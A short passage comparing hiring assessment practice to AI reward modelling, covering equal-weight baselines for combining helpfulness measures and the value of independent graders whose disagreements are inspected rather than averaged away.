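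In hiring, equal (unit) weights sometimes perform as well as optimal ones. Alignment researchers could use them as a *fixed-weight baseline* when they combine several measures of one objective, such as correctness and coherence as parts of helpfulness. The baseline makes less sense for weighting helpfulness against harmlessness, because that weight expresses a goal, and w = 0.5 is just one point on the frontier. Equal weights are also not neutral, because their effect depends on the scale of each score and, if developers respond to them, they favour whatever is cheapest to improve. Haupt and colleagues found that extra fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve about half of the benchmark questions they studied, while more pretraining was cheapest for only 14%. They infer that equal weights would push labs towards the questions that fine-tuning can improve.

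Using several independent graders matters most for developers, because extra prompts do little to correct a grader's errors. Employers could similarly have more than one supervisor rate each employee. Independence is difficult to achieve because graders should come from different pretrained models and learn from different people's judgements, and people should do some of the final evaluation directly. All of this costs money, and graders that agree may still share a mistake. Averaging can also hide a real disagreement about values. If half the graders approve of explaining how to open a locked door and the other half object, the average represents nobody's view. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends inspecting such disagreements instead of treating them as noise. A developer can then decide whether the graders need better data or whether people want different things from the assistant.
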